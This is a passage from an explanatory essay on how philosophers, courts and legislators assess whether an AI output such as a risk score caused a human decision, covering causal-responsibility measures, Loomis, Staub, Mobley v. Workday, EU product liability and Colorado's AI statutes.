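The probability of necessity uses a but-for test, based on whether the decision would have been different without the printout. Like the comparison of D(1) with D(0), it can miss the printout's influence when something else would have led to the same decision. Suppose a judge reads a cash recommendation and sets cash bail without consulting the prosecutor. Without the printout, the judge would have learned from the prosecutor about a reported missed court date and set cash bail anyway. The printout therefore fails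 the but-for test, even though the judge acted on it.

Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causation concerns what caused a particular event, rather than what tends to cause events of that kind. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three versions of the definition. In the newest, an analyst asks whether the outcome would have changed without the suspected cause, and may hold other facts fixed as they actually were. A cause must also contain nothing superfluous, so if the AI output is a cause by itself, the AI output and the weather together are not.

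In the example, the judge did not act on the prosecutor's report. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes the printout, the judge does not set cash bail, so the printout was a cause. Because the judge acted on the printout, removing the report changes nothing, whichever actual facts the analyst holds fixed, so the report was not a cause.

The versions differ on overdetermination, as when the judge considers both the printout and the report and either alone would have led to the same decision. The two older versions let the analyst imagine that the prosecutor had nothing to report. The decision then depends on the printout, so the printout counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the report. The 2015 version doesn't allow this change to the facts, and counts the printout and the report together as the cause, with each as part of it.

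All three versions count every but-for cause as a cause, so the choice between them matters only in harder cases. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that one definition is right. He also shows that the answer can depend on how much detail the analyst includes. Adding variables for how an outcome came about can turn "part of a cause" into "a cause", which would give opposing expert witnesses grounds to disagree.

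The definition also requires facts that a trial like Dane County's can't supply. The analyst has to know what the judge read, in what order, and what the judge would have done with each piece of information.

### Degree of responsibility on a three-member panel

Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the older definition into a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

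N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner was decisive, so N is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so N is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

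Suppose a three-member parole panel sees a high AI risk score and votes 3–0 to refuse release. The score's degree of responsibility depends on how many members would have voted for release without it.

| Members whose vote depended on the score | Vote without the score | Score's degree | Each member's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3–0 to refuse | 0 | 1/2 |
| One | 2–1 to refuse | 1/2 | 1/2 |
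| Two | 2–1 to release | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three | 3–0 to release | 1 | 1/2 |

If only one member's vote depended on the score, a majority would still have voted for refusal without it. But the score would have been decisive if one of the other two members had voted for release. Making the score decisive takes one change, so the degree is 1/2, although a but-for test would give zero.

These degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. If two votes depended on the score, the degrees for the score and the three members add up to 2.5. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) says the measure "does not act like probability at all". The measure also gives a member who copied the score the same 1/2 as one who studied the whole file. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, cites evidence that it roughly matches how people assign responsibility, but a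 court or regulator may have reasons to reject those intuitions.

Douer and Meyer, who proposed the entropy-based score, object that the formula is applied in hindsight to one known set of actions and ignores probabilities. They wanted a measure for designing systems, which has to average over future cases. An investigator judging one past decision does need hindsight. The harder problem is that nobody knows how the panel members would have voted without the AI's score. An investigator could put the chances at 20% for no dependent votes, 50% for one and 30% for two or more, giving an expected degree of 0.5 × ½ + 0.3 × 1 = 0.55. The reliability of that figure depends on the evidence for the three percentages.

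Chockler and Halpern define blame using a similar average, but they take the probabilities from what the person believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But if none of them knows who has the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. They add that a court may care more about what someone should have known. A doctor who had no idea that a drug was dangerous for a patient with high blood pressure has no blame based on the doctor's own beliefs, but may have a lot if the danger was well documented.

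### What the AI should have flagged

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, apply a similar standard to the AI. They study systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. They call an error inevitable if a person deciding every case would also have made it, and avoidable otherwise.

The method was tested on chest X-rays that might show pneumonia. A weaker AI model served as the AI, and a stronger one stood in for the doctor.

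| Error | Number | Whom the method holds responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable, flagged | 2 | The human |
| Inevitable, not flagged | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |

Causation supports assigning responsibility this way for the 73 avoidable errors, because the "doctor" would have read those X-rays correctly. It doesn't for the 83 inevitable errors that the AI did not flag, because flagging them would have led to the same mistakes. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin acknowledge this but still hold the AI and the designers responsible, because a responsible AI should always consider whether asking for help might prevent an error.

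That may be a sensible rule, since a designer shouldn't get credit just because the doctor would also have been wrong. But it is a norm about how AI systems should behave. The method assigns 156 of the 158 errors to the AI and its designers, more than twice the 73 in which using the AI made the difference. The method's overall measure of blame for using the system also shrinks if the AI makes decisions cheaper, which is another judgement about fairness.

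Because the researchers simulated the doctor with software, they knew what it would have decided for every X-ray, which they could not have known for a real doctor.

The method also has no separate category for a reviewer whom the AI misleads. Suppose the AI flags an X-ray for review, and the doctor accepts the AI's mistaken reading but would have read the X-ray correctly alone. The method counts the error as avoidable and holds the AI and the designers responsible, on the grounds that the AI could have prevented the error by requesting human review, even though it did request review in this case.

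### Evidence from the case itself

An investigator who wants more than a probability based on similar cases has to look at how the decision came about.

**Access logs** are better at ruling influence out than at proving it. If a caseworker opened an AI summary only after signing the decision, reading it can't have influenced that decision. People do sometimes decide before they see the output, as in the experiment with simulated injured children. But a log only records who opened the output, and the output can also influence a decision indirectly. In Dane County, the lawyers had the printout too, so it could have influenced a judge through them even if the judge never looked at it. And even if a caseworker opened the summary before deciding, the log doesn't show that they read it or that it affected the decision.

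**A decision recorded before the person saw the output** is the best evidence of D(0), the decision the person would have made without the output. If a judge enters "signature bond" at 9:02, opens the printout at 9:03 and sets cash bail at 9:10, the printout is the obvious explanation for the change, though a prosecutor may have spoken in between. If the two decisions match, the printout probably didn't change the outcome, but it could have kept the judge from having second thoughts.

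The record is worth little if people can see the AI output before filling it in, so the software should lock the entry before showing the output. Some people will also enter a careless guess because they know they can change their decision later. Asking for a first decision can also reduce the AI's influence, as it apparently did among the veterinary radiologists. An institution that adopts this practice will therefore have better evidence about its decisions, but will also change them somewhat.

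**Replaying the case with other people** gives an estimate for this file. Suppose 40 judges from other counties review it, half with the printout and half without. If 18 of the 20 with the printout and 6 of the 20 without it choose cash bail, then p₁ is 90%, p₀ is 30%, and PN is between 67% and 78%. This range is much narrower than the one from the whole trial, but with so few judges, the 95% interval for the 67% lower bound is about 34% to 83%.

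The calculation also treats the original judge as a random member of the group. If that judge is known for setting cash bail in nearly every case like this one, the printout probably mattered less than the replay suggests. The other judges should not know the original decision or why they are being asked. They will also lack any information the first judge picked up in the courtroom.

### A judge's own account in *State v. Loomis*

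The person who made the decision can also say what they would have done without the output. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) shows how much a court may accept on the basis of such a statement.

In August 2013, a judge in La Crosse County sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision for fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge had a report from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment whose developer keeps the scoring method secret. The report rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his history on supervision), and the risk assessment, which suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend".

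Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that using the score had violated his right to due process. In January 2015, nearly 17 months after the sentencing, the same judge denied the request. The judge explained that the score had corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that the score was "not determinative" because the judge had explained that other, independent factors supported the conclusion.

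Other factors could support the sentence even if the judge would not have chosen it without the score. The maximum for the two offences was 17 and a half years, so the same factors could have supported many different sentences, including a shorter one. Loomis's lawyer conceded at oral argument that he would not be challenging the same sentence if it had made no reference to COMPAS. That concession bears on whether the sentence would have been acceptable without the score, but it doesn't show that the judge would have imposed it.

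A person can also rely on a score even if they would have made the same decision without it. According to Rosenberg's *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (2015), written for Loomis, the state first argued that the judge had not relied on the score but dropped that argument on appeal. The judge could have given the score real weight even though the other reasons were enough for the same decision.

There were other strong reasons. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it, and the plea agreement dismissed those charges but allowed the judge to consider them. The judge concluded that Loomis had at least been in the car. The score may not have been very independent evidence. The defence's expert testified that the scales for reoffending and violence used only a person's current age, age at first offence, and criminal history. The judge already had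 Loomis's criminal history, so a score that corroborated the judge's view of it may have partly repeated the same evidence.

The judge's statement deserves some weight, because nobody else had direct access to the reasoning. But the judge made it long after the event, in answer to a challenge, when saying otherwise would have helped Loomis get a new hearing. Even a sincere judge could be wrong, as some participants in the hiring and shopping experiments were wrong about what had influenced them. Those participants were volunteers making low-stakes choices, so judges may not be equally mistaken, but there is too little basis for assuming that training gives judges reliable knowledge of what they would have done.

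A person who says "I would have decided the same way" is also likely to be right about most decisions, whether or not they can tell what influenced them. *Man and machine* concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. If the Dane County printout never led a judge to decide against its recommendation, about 84% of the cash-bail decisions that followed a cash recommendation would have been the same without it. A judge who always gave this answer would be right in about 84% of those cases, but wrong in every case where the printout changed the decision.

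How far such a statement should move an investigator depends on how often people say it when it is false. Suppose there is a 16% chance that the output changed a decision, and that judges say "it made no difference" in 95% of the cases where that is true and 80% of those where it is false. Hearing the statement lowers the chance only from 16% to about 14%:

(0.16 × 0.80) / (0.16 × 0.80 + 0.84 × 0.95) = 0.14

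On the same assumptions, if a judge said that the output had changed the decision, the chance that it had would rise to 43%, because judges would rarely say so when it had not.

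## How tort law tests causation when a human decides last

A court deciding whether an AI output caused someone's loss usually starts from tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. American courts ask two separate questions, though their rules differ somewhat by state. The first, factual cause, is whether the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm. The second, scope of liability (traditionally called proximate cause), is whether the harm is closely enough connected to the conduct for the defendant to have to pay. A 2005 draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, covers the two questions in separate chapters.

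A person who makes the final decision complicates both questions. The person may have had other reasons for the decision, which casts doubt on factual cause. Their judgement also comes between the AI output and the harm, which casts doubt on scope.

### A bad score and a bad reference

Suppose AI software gives a job applicant a very low score because it has confused two people's records. A former employer has also written a damning and false reference letter. The reviewer reads both and rejects the applicant, but would have done so because of either one alone. Assume that the vendor and the former employer both acted wrongfully, so only causation is in dispute.

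The usual test for factual cause is the but-for test. Open Casebook, a library of legal teaching materials, reproduces the Restatement's version, under which conduct is a factual cause if "the harm would not have occurred absent the conduct". Either the score or the letter alone would have led to a rejection, so neither is a factual cause under this test. The applicant therefore can't recover damages from anyone, even though they would not have been rejected if everyone had behaved properly.

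Courts developed the substantial factor test partly to avoid this result. In *Anderson*, a Minnesota case from 1920, a fire started by a railway merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. The Petrie-Flom Center (2022) explains that the case came to stand for holding defendants liable even when they were only one of several sufficient causes, and that courts sometimes justified this by calling the defendant's conduct a "substantial factor". According to Garmisa (2021), the first two versions of the Restatement included the test, but the third dropped it.

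One criticism of the substantial-factor test is that the word "substantial" gives jurors no way to find out whether the score contributed. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Mahoney, the third Restatement's view is that factual cause is not a matter of degree, and that asking how substantial a cause was can make the burden of proof heavier or lighter than it should be. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), the highest court in Massachusetts called the test "unnecessarily confusing" and abandoned it.

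California's standard jury instruction keeps the phrase "substantial factor" and includes an optional sentence stating that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without that conduct. This sentence largely turns the instruction into the but-for test. Without it, jurors can hold both the vendor and the former employer responsible, but they have to decide for themselves what "substantial" means.

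Defenders of the test can reply that an imprecise question is better than a precise one with an indefensible answer. It also lets jurors dismiss a trivial contribution, and it can help people exposed to asbestos from many sources, who may have no way to prove that any one exposure was necessary for their illness. (Colorado's 2024 AI statute used the same phrase, but with its own definition.)

The NESS test handles the two documents more exactly. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set", and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed the test from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. One such set contains the low score, the fact that the reviewer read it, and the reviewer's practice of rejecting anyone with a score that low. Those conditions were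 enough to produce a rejection without the letter, but not without the score, so the score was a cause. The letter was also a cause, by the same reasoning.

The third Restatement reaches the same result through a separate section on multiple sufficient causes, which Sebok (2024) discusses. Each act counts as a factual cause if it alone would have caused the harm at the same time. The Restatement also recognises what Morrison Mahoney calls "sufficient causal sets", an approach close to the NESS test. Some critics think this goes too far. Under this approach, if a reviewer rejects anyone with three or more black marks and an applicant has seven, each mark is a cause, although no single mark was necessary or sufficient.

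### If the reviewer never opened the score

Suppose the reviewer read the letter and rejected the applicant without opening the score. The score was then not a cause under any of these tests. It would have been enough for a rejection if the reviewer had read it, but the NESS test counts only conditions that actually existed.

If the reviewer would have opened the score had there been no letter, the applicant would have failed anyway. The letter is therefore not a but-for cause, even though it was the only one of the two documents the reviewer acted on, but it is a cause under the NESS test.

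| Test | Reviewer read both | Reviewer read only the letter | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither is a cause | The letter is a cause only if the reviewer would not have gone on to open the score | Removing one document at a time; the probability of necessity |
| Substantial factor | Probably both | The letter | None |
| NESS | Both | The letter | Testing every combination, plus evidence of what the reviewer read |

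An experiment can show how often two documents were each sufficient. Suppose 400 reviewers look at the same file, divided at random into four groups of 100:

| Documents in the file | Rejections |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Score alone | 80 |
| Letter alone | 80 |
| Both | 85 |

Removing the score from the full file lowers rejections by only 5. If a bad document never helps an applicant, the score was a but-for cause of 5 of the 85 rejections, or about 6%.

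Compared with the file that has neither document, the score alone adds 70 rejections per 100 reviewers, the letter alone adds 70, and both together add only 75. If the groups are interchangeable, at least 65 reviewers in 100 (70 + 70 − 75) would reject the applicant because of either document alone. Under the NESS test, the score was therefore a cause of most of the rejections by reviewers who read it. The experiment can't show whether a particular reviewer read the score, so a court would also need access logs or testimony.

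The "substantial factor" test has no minimum size for a contribution, so none of these figures corresponds to it. Each document's Shapley value would be 37.5 points, but a court would still have to decide whether that was substantial.

### More likely than not

In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff has to prove causation on the balance of the evidence. Robertson (2009) notes that lawyers often describe this standard as a likelihood of more than 50%. Taken literally, that description requires a probability of necessity above one half.

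A randomised trial gives a lower limit on that probability of 1 − p₀/p₁, where p₀ is the rejection rate without the AI output and p₁ is the rate with it. This limit exceeds one half only if the output more than doubles the rejection rate. American courts have used this doubling rule mainly in cases about drugs and toxic substances, where doctors often can't tell what caused a particular person's illness. In 1995, for example, a federal appeals court required families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects to show that it had more than doubled the risk.

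Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation* explains that the special difficulty in toxic-substance cases is connecting a substance to a particular disease, but the plaintiff still has to prove factual causation. Statistics are one way to meet that requirement. Treating 1 − p₀/p₁ as the probability for one applicant requires four assumptions:

- The cases with and without the output were otherwise comparable.
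- The output never saved anyone who would otherwise have failed.
- The applicant's chances were typical of the group.
- The two rates are accurate enough that chance error doesn't matter.

Few of the effects measured so far would meet the doubling rule. The Dane County printout had a factor of only 1.19. In the hiring experiment with planted bias, severely biased recommendations raised the share of participants favouring White candidates for high-status jobs from 49% to 90%. Even this large effect is less than a doubling, and it puts the lower limit on the probability of causation at about 46%.

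In hiring, the rejection rate is often too high to double. If an employer rejects 95% of applicants without the software, even a faulty score that guaranteed rejection would raise the rate by only 5 points, and 95 of every 100 people it affected would have been rejected anyway. An applicant would need evidence about similar people. If the employer normally rejected 20% of applicants with the same qualifications, but rejected 70% of those with the faulty score, the probability that the score caused a rejection would be at least 1 − 20/70, or 71%.

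### Objections to using group statistics

As that example also shows, the first problem with group statistics is that the choice of group can decide the case. The same applicant belongs to several groups, such as all applicants, those with a particular degree, and those who applied in March, and the rate may double in one but not in another. Choosing the group before looking at the results leaves less room for manipulation, but it doesn't show which group is right.

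Courts can also misuse the doubling rule by treating a smaller increase as proof that the output was not the cause. Because 1 − p₀/p₁ is only a lower limit, the true probability of causation can exceed one half without a doubling if the output helped some people while harming others. The rule makes more sense as one way to prove causation than as a requirement. Someone who can show that the reviewer had approved the application before opening the score should not also have to show a doubling.

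A third objection is that statistics alone may not be the right kind of evidence for a verdict. In an example by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 of them paid. A randomly chosen spectator has a 50.1% chance of not having paid, but most people would hesitate to order that spectator to pay damages without other evidence. The objection is weaker when the defendant is a vendor whose software affected the whole group, because the statistics at least concern the vendor's own conduct. But relying on them could still lead a court to compensate an applicant whom the software never harmed.

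Finally, a threshold produces all-or-nothing results. If the four assumptions hold, a faulty tool that multiplies rejections by 1.9 causes about 47% of them, but no rejected applicant can prove that the tool caused their rejection. If the tool multiplies rejections by 2.1, it causes about 52% of them, and every rejected applicant can prove it. A vendor whose tool stayed just below the threshold could harm thousands of people without paying any of them.

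### Paying for a lost chance

An alternative is to treat the lost chance as the harm and award damages in proportion to it:

damages = (chance without the wrong − chance with it) × value of what the person could have won

The English case *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911) involved a selection decision much like the ones that triage software affects. A theatre manager had promised to choose 12 of 50 beauty contest finalists for acting engagements, but failed to give one finalist a reasonable opportunity to attend the selection. Nobody could say whether he would have picked her. The court still upheld an award of £100 for the chance she had lost.

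Suppose a faulty score lowers an applicant's chance of getting a job from 30% to 10%, and the job is worth $50,000 more to the applicant than the alternative. The lost chance is worth 20% of $50,000, or $10,000. Under the ordinary standard, the applicant would probably get nothing, because a rise in the rejection rate from 70% to 90% puts the lower limit on the probability of necessity at only 22%.

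Proportional damages suit software that repeats the same mistake. If 1,000 applicants each lose a 20% chance of a job because of the score, about 200 of them lose a job they would otherwise have gotten. Compensating all 1,000 for the lost chance would cost the vendor roughly what those 200 jobs were worth, even though nobody knows which applicants lost them.

The disadvantage is that most of the money goes to people who would not have got the job anyway. Courts also worry that the approach would allow lawsuits over remote chances. Many of the American states that accept it do so only for medical negligence, and other states reject it altogether. *Chaplin* was a contract case, so it doesn't establish that a rejected applicant can recover for a lost chance from a vendor they have no contract with.

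### The human as an intervening cause

Even if the score was a factual cause of the rejection, the vendor may argue that the reviewer's decision puts the rejection outside the scope of the vendor's liability. An act that comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm is an intervening cause, but it ends the defendant's liability only if it is also a superseding cause. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court gave the traditional definition of a superseding cause as one "of independent origin that was not foreseeable".

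A reviewer who relies on an AI score will rarely fit that definition, since vendors sell scores for people to rely on. Careless reliance can also be foreseeable. After so many experiments on automation bias, a vendor would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected a busy reviewer to skip the checks recommended in the manual. The vendor's argument would be stronger if an employer used a score designed for scheduling interviews to decide whom to fire.

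*Staub* is the leading American case on upstream influence over a decision that someone else makes, though it did not involve AI. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an Army reservist. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, and her supervisor, Michael Korenchuk, resented his military duties. Mulally gave him a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that, according to Staub, did not exist. Korenchuk later reported that Staub had disobeyed the warning by leaving his desk without telling a supervisor. Staub said he had left a voicemail.

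Linda Buck, the vice president of human resources, decided to fire Staub after hearing a colleague's complaint about him and reviewing his personnel file. She had no hostility toward the military. A jury awarded Staub $57,640, but an appeals court reversed the verdict because Buck had not relied blindly on the two supervisors.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service and intends the act to lead to a punishment such as dismissal, and if the act is a proximate cause of the punishment that follows. Buck's own judgement was also a proximate cause, but a harm can have more than one proximate cause. If a judgement like Buck's ruled out liability, an employer could avoid it by having someone in another office read the file before firing anyone.

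### What an independent investigation has to exclude

The hospital also argued that an independent investigation should protect an employer, but the court declined to make that a general rule. The employer is not liable if the investigation leads to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased report. The report may remain a cause, however, if the investigator takes it into account without determining that the dismissal was "entirely justified" apart from the supervisor's recommendation.

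This is similar to choosing a baseline for an ablation. An investigator has to remove the biased material and anything that depends on it. Removing Korenchuk's accusation is not enough if Mulally's warning is still in the file Buck reviews. Likewise, checking an AI score against an AI summary is not an independent check if both rest on the same mistaken record.

A dismissal can also be "entirely justified" by other facts even though nobody would have ordered it without the supervisor's error. The Wisconsin court's reasoning in *Loomis* left the same gap between justifying a decision and showing that it would have happened anyway.

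Under the statute in *Staub*, the employee has to show that military service was a motivating factor, and the employer then has to prove that it would have taken the same action anyway. Who has the burden of proof matters a lot when measurements leave a wide range. With the range of 16% to 100% from the Dane County trial, neither the county nor a defendant who got cash bail after a cash recommendation could prove whether the printout probably made the difference.

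Two later appeals court decisions show how much the quality of an investigation matters. In *Woods v. City of Berwyn* (2015), a board held a full hearing before dismissing a firefighter, and the court found that the board's independent evaluation of the evidence broke the causal link between his superior's alleged bias and the dismissal. In *Vasquez v. Empress Ambulance Service* (2016), a woman accused a colleague of sexual harassment, and he gave their employer fabricated evidence against her. She offered to show the employer her phone, but the employer refused to look and fired her. The court allowed her claim to proceed on the theory that the employer had been negligent in acting on his accusations.

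### Whether the analogy extends to AI

Some of *Staub* applies easily to AI. A reviewer's exercise of judgement doesn't by itself remove the influence of a biased score, and neither does an investigation that relies on the score for its facts. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, would have focused on delegation. In his view, an employer delegates the decision to whoever made the recommendation if its manager rubber-stamps it, but not if the manager investigates reasonably and finds too little evidence to dispute the information. He compared such a manager with a judge who believes a witness.

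The majority rejected the comparison with a witness because the supervisors and Buck were all acting for the same employer. An outside vendor's score falls between a witness's testimony and a supervisor's input. Like the testimony, it comes from outside the employer, but the employer has paid for it and built it into its own process.

Intent is a bigger obstacle, because *Staub* required the supervisor to want the punishment or be substantially certain that it would follow. Software has no intent in the legal sense, and a vendor that accidentally trains a biased model doesn't intend to reject anyone for their race or age. *Staub* could apply fairly directly to a manager who deliberately configured a tool to screen out reservists, but a claim over accidental bias needs a legal theory that doesn't require intent.

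*Vasquez* suggests one possibility, since the claim depended partly on the employer's negligence, although the colleague in that case still acted out of a discriminatory motive. A disparate impact claim is a closer fit. It alleges that a practice, whatever its purpose, disproportionately harms a protected group, but it still requires proof that the practice caused the disparity.

### What *Mobley v. Workday* has decided

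A claim of this kind has survived in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through the platform of Workday, a human resources software company. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

U.S. District Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California allowed the disparate-impact claims in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024) to proceed. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if the employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting applicants, to its software. A spreadsheet maker would not be an agent just because an employer used its spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, since the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. According to the complaint, Workday's software takes part by recommending some applicants and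 rejecting others.

Agency depends on which function the employer handed over, while causation depends on what would have happened without the software. A vendor could therefore be an agent even if reviewers would have rejected the same people without its scores. The spreadsheet in Lin's example could determine thousands of rejections without making its maker an agent.

Lin considered causation separately and found the allegations plausible, which let the lawsuit continue but did not prove causation. She relied on claims that Workday had trained its AI on biased data and on the number and timing of the rejections. One arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied. The timing suggests that no person read the application, but an automatic rejection could come from a rule the employer set, such as a licence requirement, rather than from Workday's AI.

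The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because the complaint did not adequately allege that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. Even if Workday knew the tools had discriminatory effects, that would not have been enough to show intent.

In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) proposes extending the agency test to software that only makes recommendations. Chang argues that if recruiters are free to reject a recommendation but almost never do, the vendor should count as an agent because its output carries the same weight as an automatic rejection. But a low override rate, like a high agreement rate, is weak evidence of influence, and it shows little about delegation without evidence of how recruiters worked.

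Chang also cites *Staub* to support liability for biased recommendations that a person later approves. The case supports the idea that approval doesn't break the chain of causation, but it doesn't resolve the problem of intent.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action against Workday. Workday argued that employers used its features differently. Judge Rita Lin replied that whether the system had a disparate impact was a question common to all the applicants, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the system's recommendations. The applicants alleged that they shared the same injury because they all had to compete "on unequal footing".

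That injury resembles a lost chance more than a lost job. It makes a collective case easier to organise, because the applicants do not have to start by proving who would have been hired. But the effect on jobs still depends on how much weight employers gave the recommendations. If an employer ignored them, even a badly biased system would not have changed whom it hired.

Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software penalises signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools don't make hiring decisions. It also argues, HR Dive reports, that the federal age discrimination statute doesn't allow disparate-impact claims by job applicants.

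More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November 2026, in which Workday asks Lin to break up the collective and refuse broader class actions. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert had no data on age and declined to give an opinion on causation. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software changed anyone's chances.

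One of Workday's arguments is a rough natural experiment. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because the reports come from people suing over rejections. A useful comparison would need the success rates of all applicants, by age, at both groups of employers. Comparing rates before and after an employer switched on a feature, with employers that made no change as a control group, would be better still, because each employer chooses which features to use.

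### Presumptions of causation in the European Union

The European Union has instead chosen to make causation easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but normally still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

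Two presumptions can help a claimant prove causation. A court must presume a causal link if the claimant has established that the product was defective and that the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. It must also presume one if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that the link is likely. The directive's introductory text gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

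Suppose defective software misses a tumour on a scan, a doctor accepts the result, and late treatment harms the patient. Such a defect typically leads to missed tumours and late treatment, so a court might presume that it caused the harm. The manufacturer could try to show that the doctor would have missed the tumour anyway, perhaps using a diagnosis the doctor recorded before seeing the software's result. Without such a record, uncertainty about what the doctor would have done would count against the manufacturer rather than the patient. Under the directive, the doctor's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owed the patient, though the manufacturer might be able to recover part of it from the doctor or hospital.

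The presumptions would not help the job applicant with the faulty score. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data. Discrimination and purely financial losses, such as missing out on a salary, do not trigger liability under it by themselves.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have created a presumption for fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Even that proposal was not meant for cases where an AI system only gave information or advice that a person took into account before acting. The drafters reasoned that the harm could then be traced to a human act, so proving causation would be no harder than in a case without AI. This may be true of the link between the reviewer's decision and the applicant's loss, but it leaves out the difficulty of proving that the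 AI output changed the decision.

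## Legal thresholds for AI influence in statutes

In tort law, causation becomes an issue after someone has suffered a loss. Some newer laws raise it earlier, because they apply only if an AI output influences a decision enough. An employer's duty to tell applicants about its software, or to offer them human review, can therefore depend on how much the software influenced the decision. The Dane County researchers used 1,891 cases to study this kind of question.

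Legislators and courts have set these thresholds in three main ways. A design threshold depends on what a tool produces or what its vendor sells it for, such as scoring job applicants. A use threshold depends on what people do with the output, such as whether they check anything else. An effect threshold depends on whether the output changes decisions.

| Law | Wording | Type of threshold | Status in late 2026 |
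|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act | "Substantial factor" | Use, plus the capacity to change a decision | Replaced before anyone implemented it |
| Colorado, 2026 act | "Materially influence" | Use and effect | Applies from January 1, 2027; court challenge pending |
| EU data protection law | "Draws strongly" | Use | In force |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | "Substantially assist or replace" | Use | Enforced since July 2023 |
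| California privacy regulations | "Substantially replace" | Use | Duties start January 1, 2027 |

### Colorado's move from capacity to effect

Colorado's 2024 act covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", such as one about a job or a loan. The term "substantial factor" comes from tort law, but the act defined it differently, as an AI output that assisted in the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". A score that could tip a close case would qualify even in a case where it changed nothing. A company could therefore check whether it was covered by looking at its procedures, without estimating what staff would have decided unaided. The easiest way to avoid coverage on paper would have been to declare that staff did not base decisions on the output.

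Industry groups objected to the act's other requirements, and the AI company xAI sued to block it. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the duties to manage risks and assess impacts, and focuses on telling people about the technology and letting them contest the results.

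Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The technology's output must be a more than minimal factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

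The second condition has two possible readings. If "affects the outcome" means that the decision would have been different without the output, the condition is a but-for test. But the list that follows suggests that scoring or ranking is itself a way of affecting the outcome. On that reading, a score that a manager consults could meet the condition by altering how the manager decides, even if the manager would have made the same choice without it.

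Several duties depend on whether a tool meets the threshold. An organisation must give notice before using a covered tool. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the tool's role, and the person can ask to correct the data and have a human review the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, but the threshold can also matter in private lawsuits, because under the act a developer is liable for unlawful discrimination under state law only to the extent that its tool materially influenced the decision.

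### A presumption based on agreement

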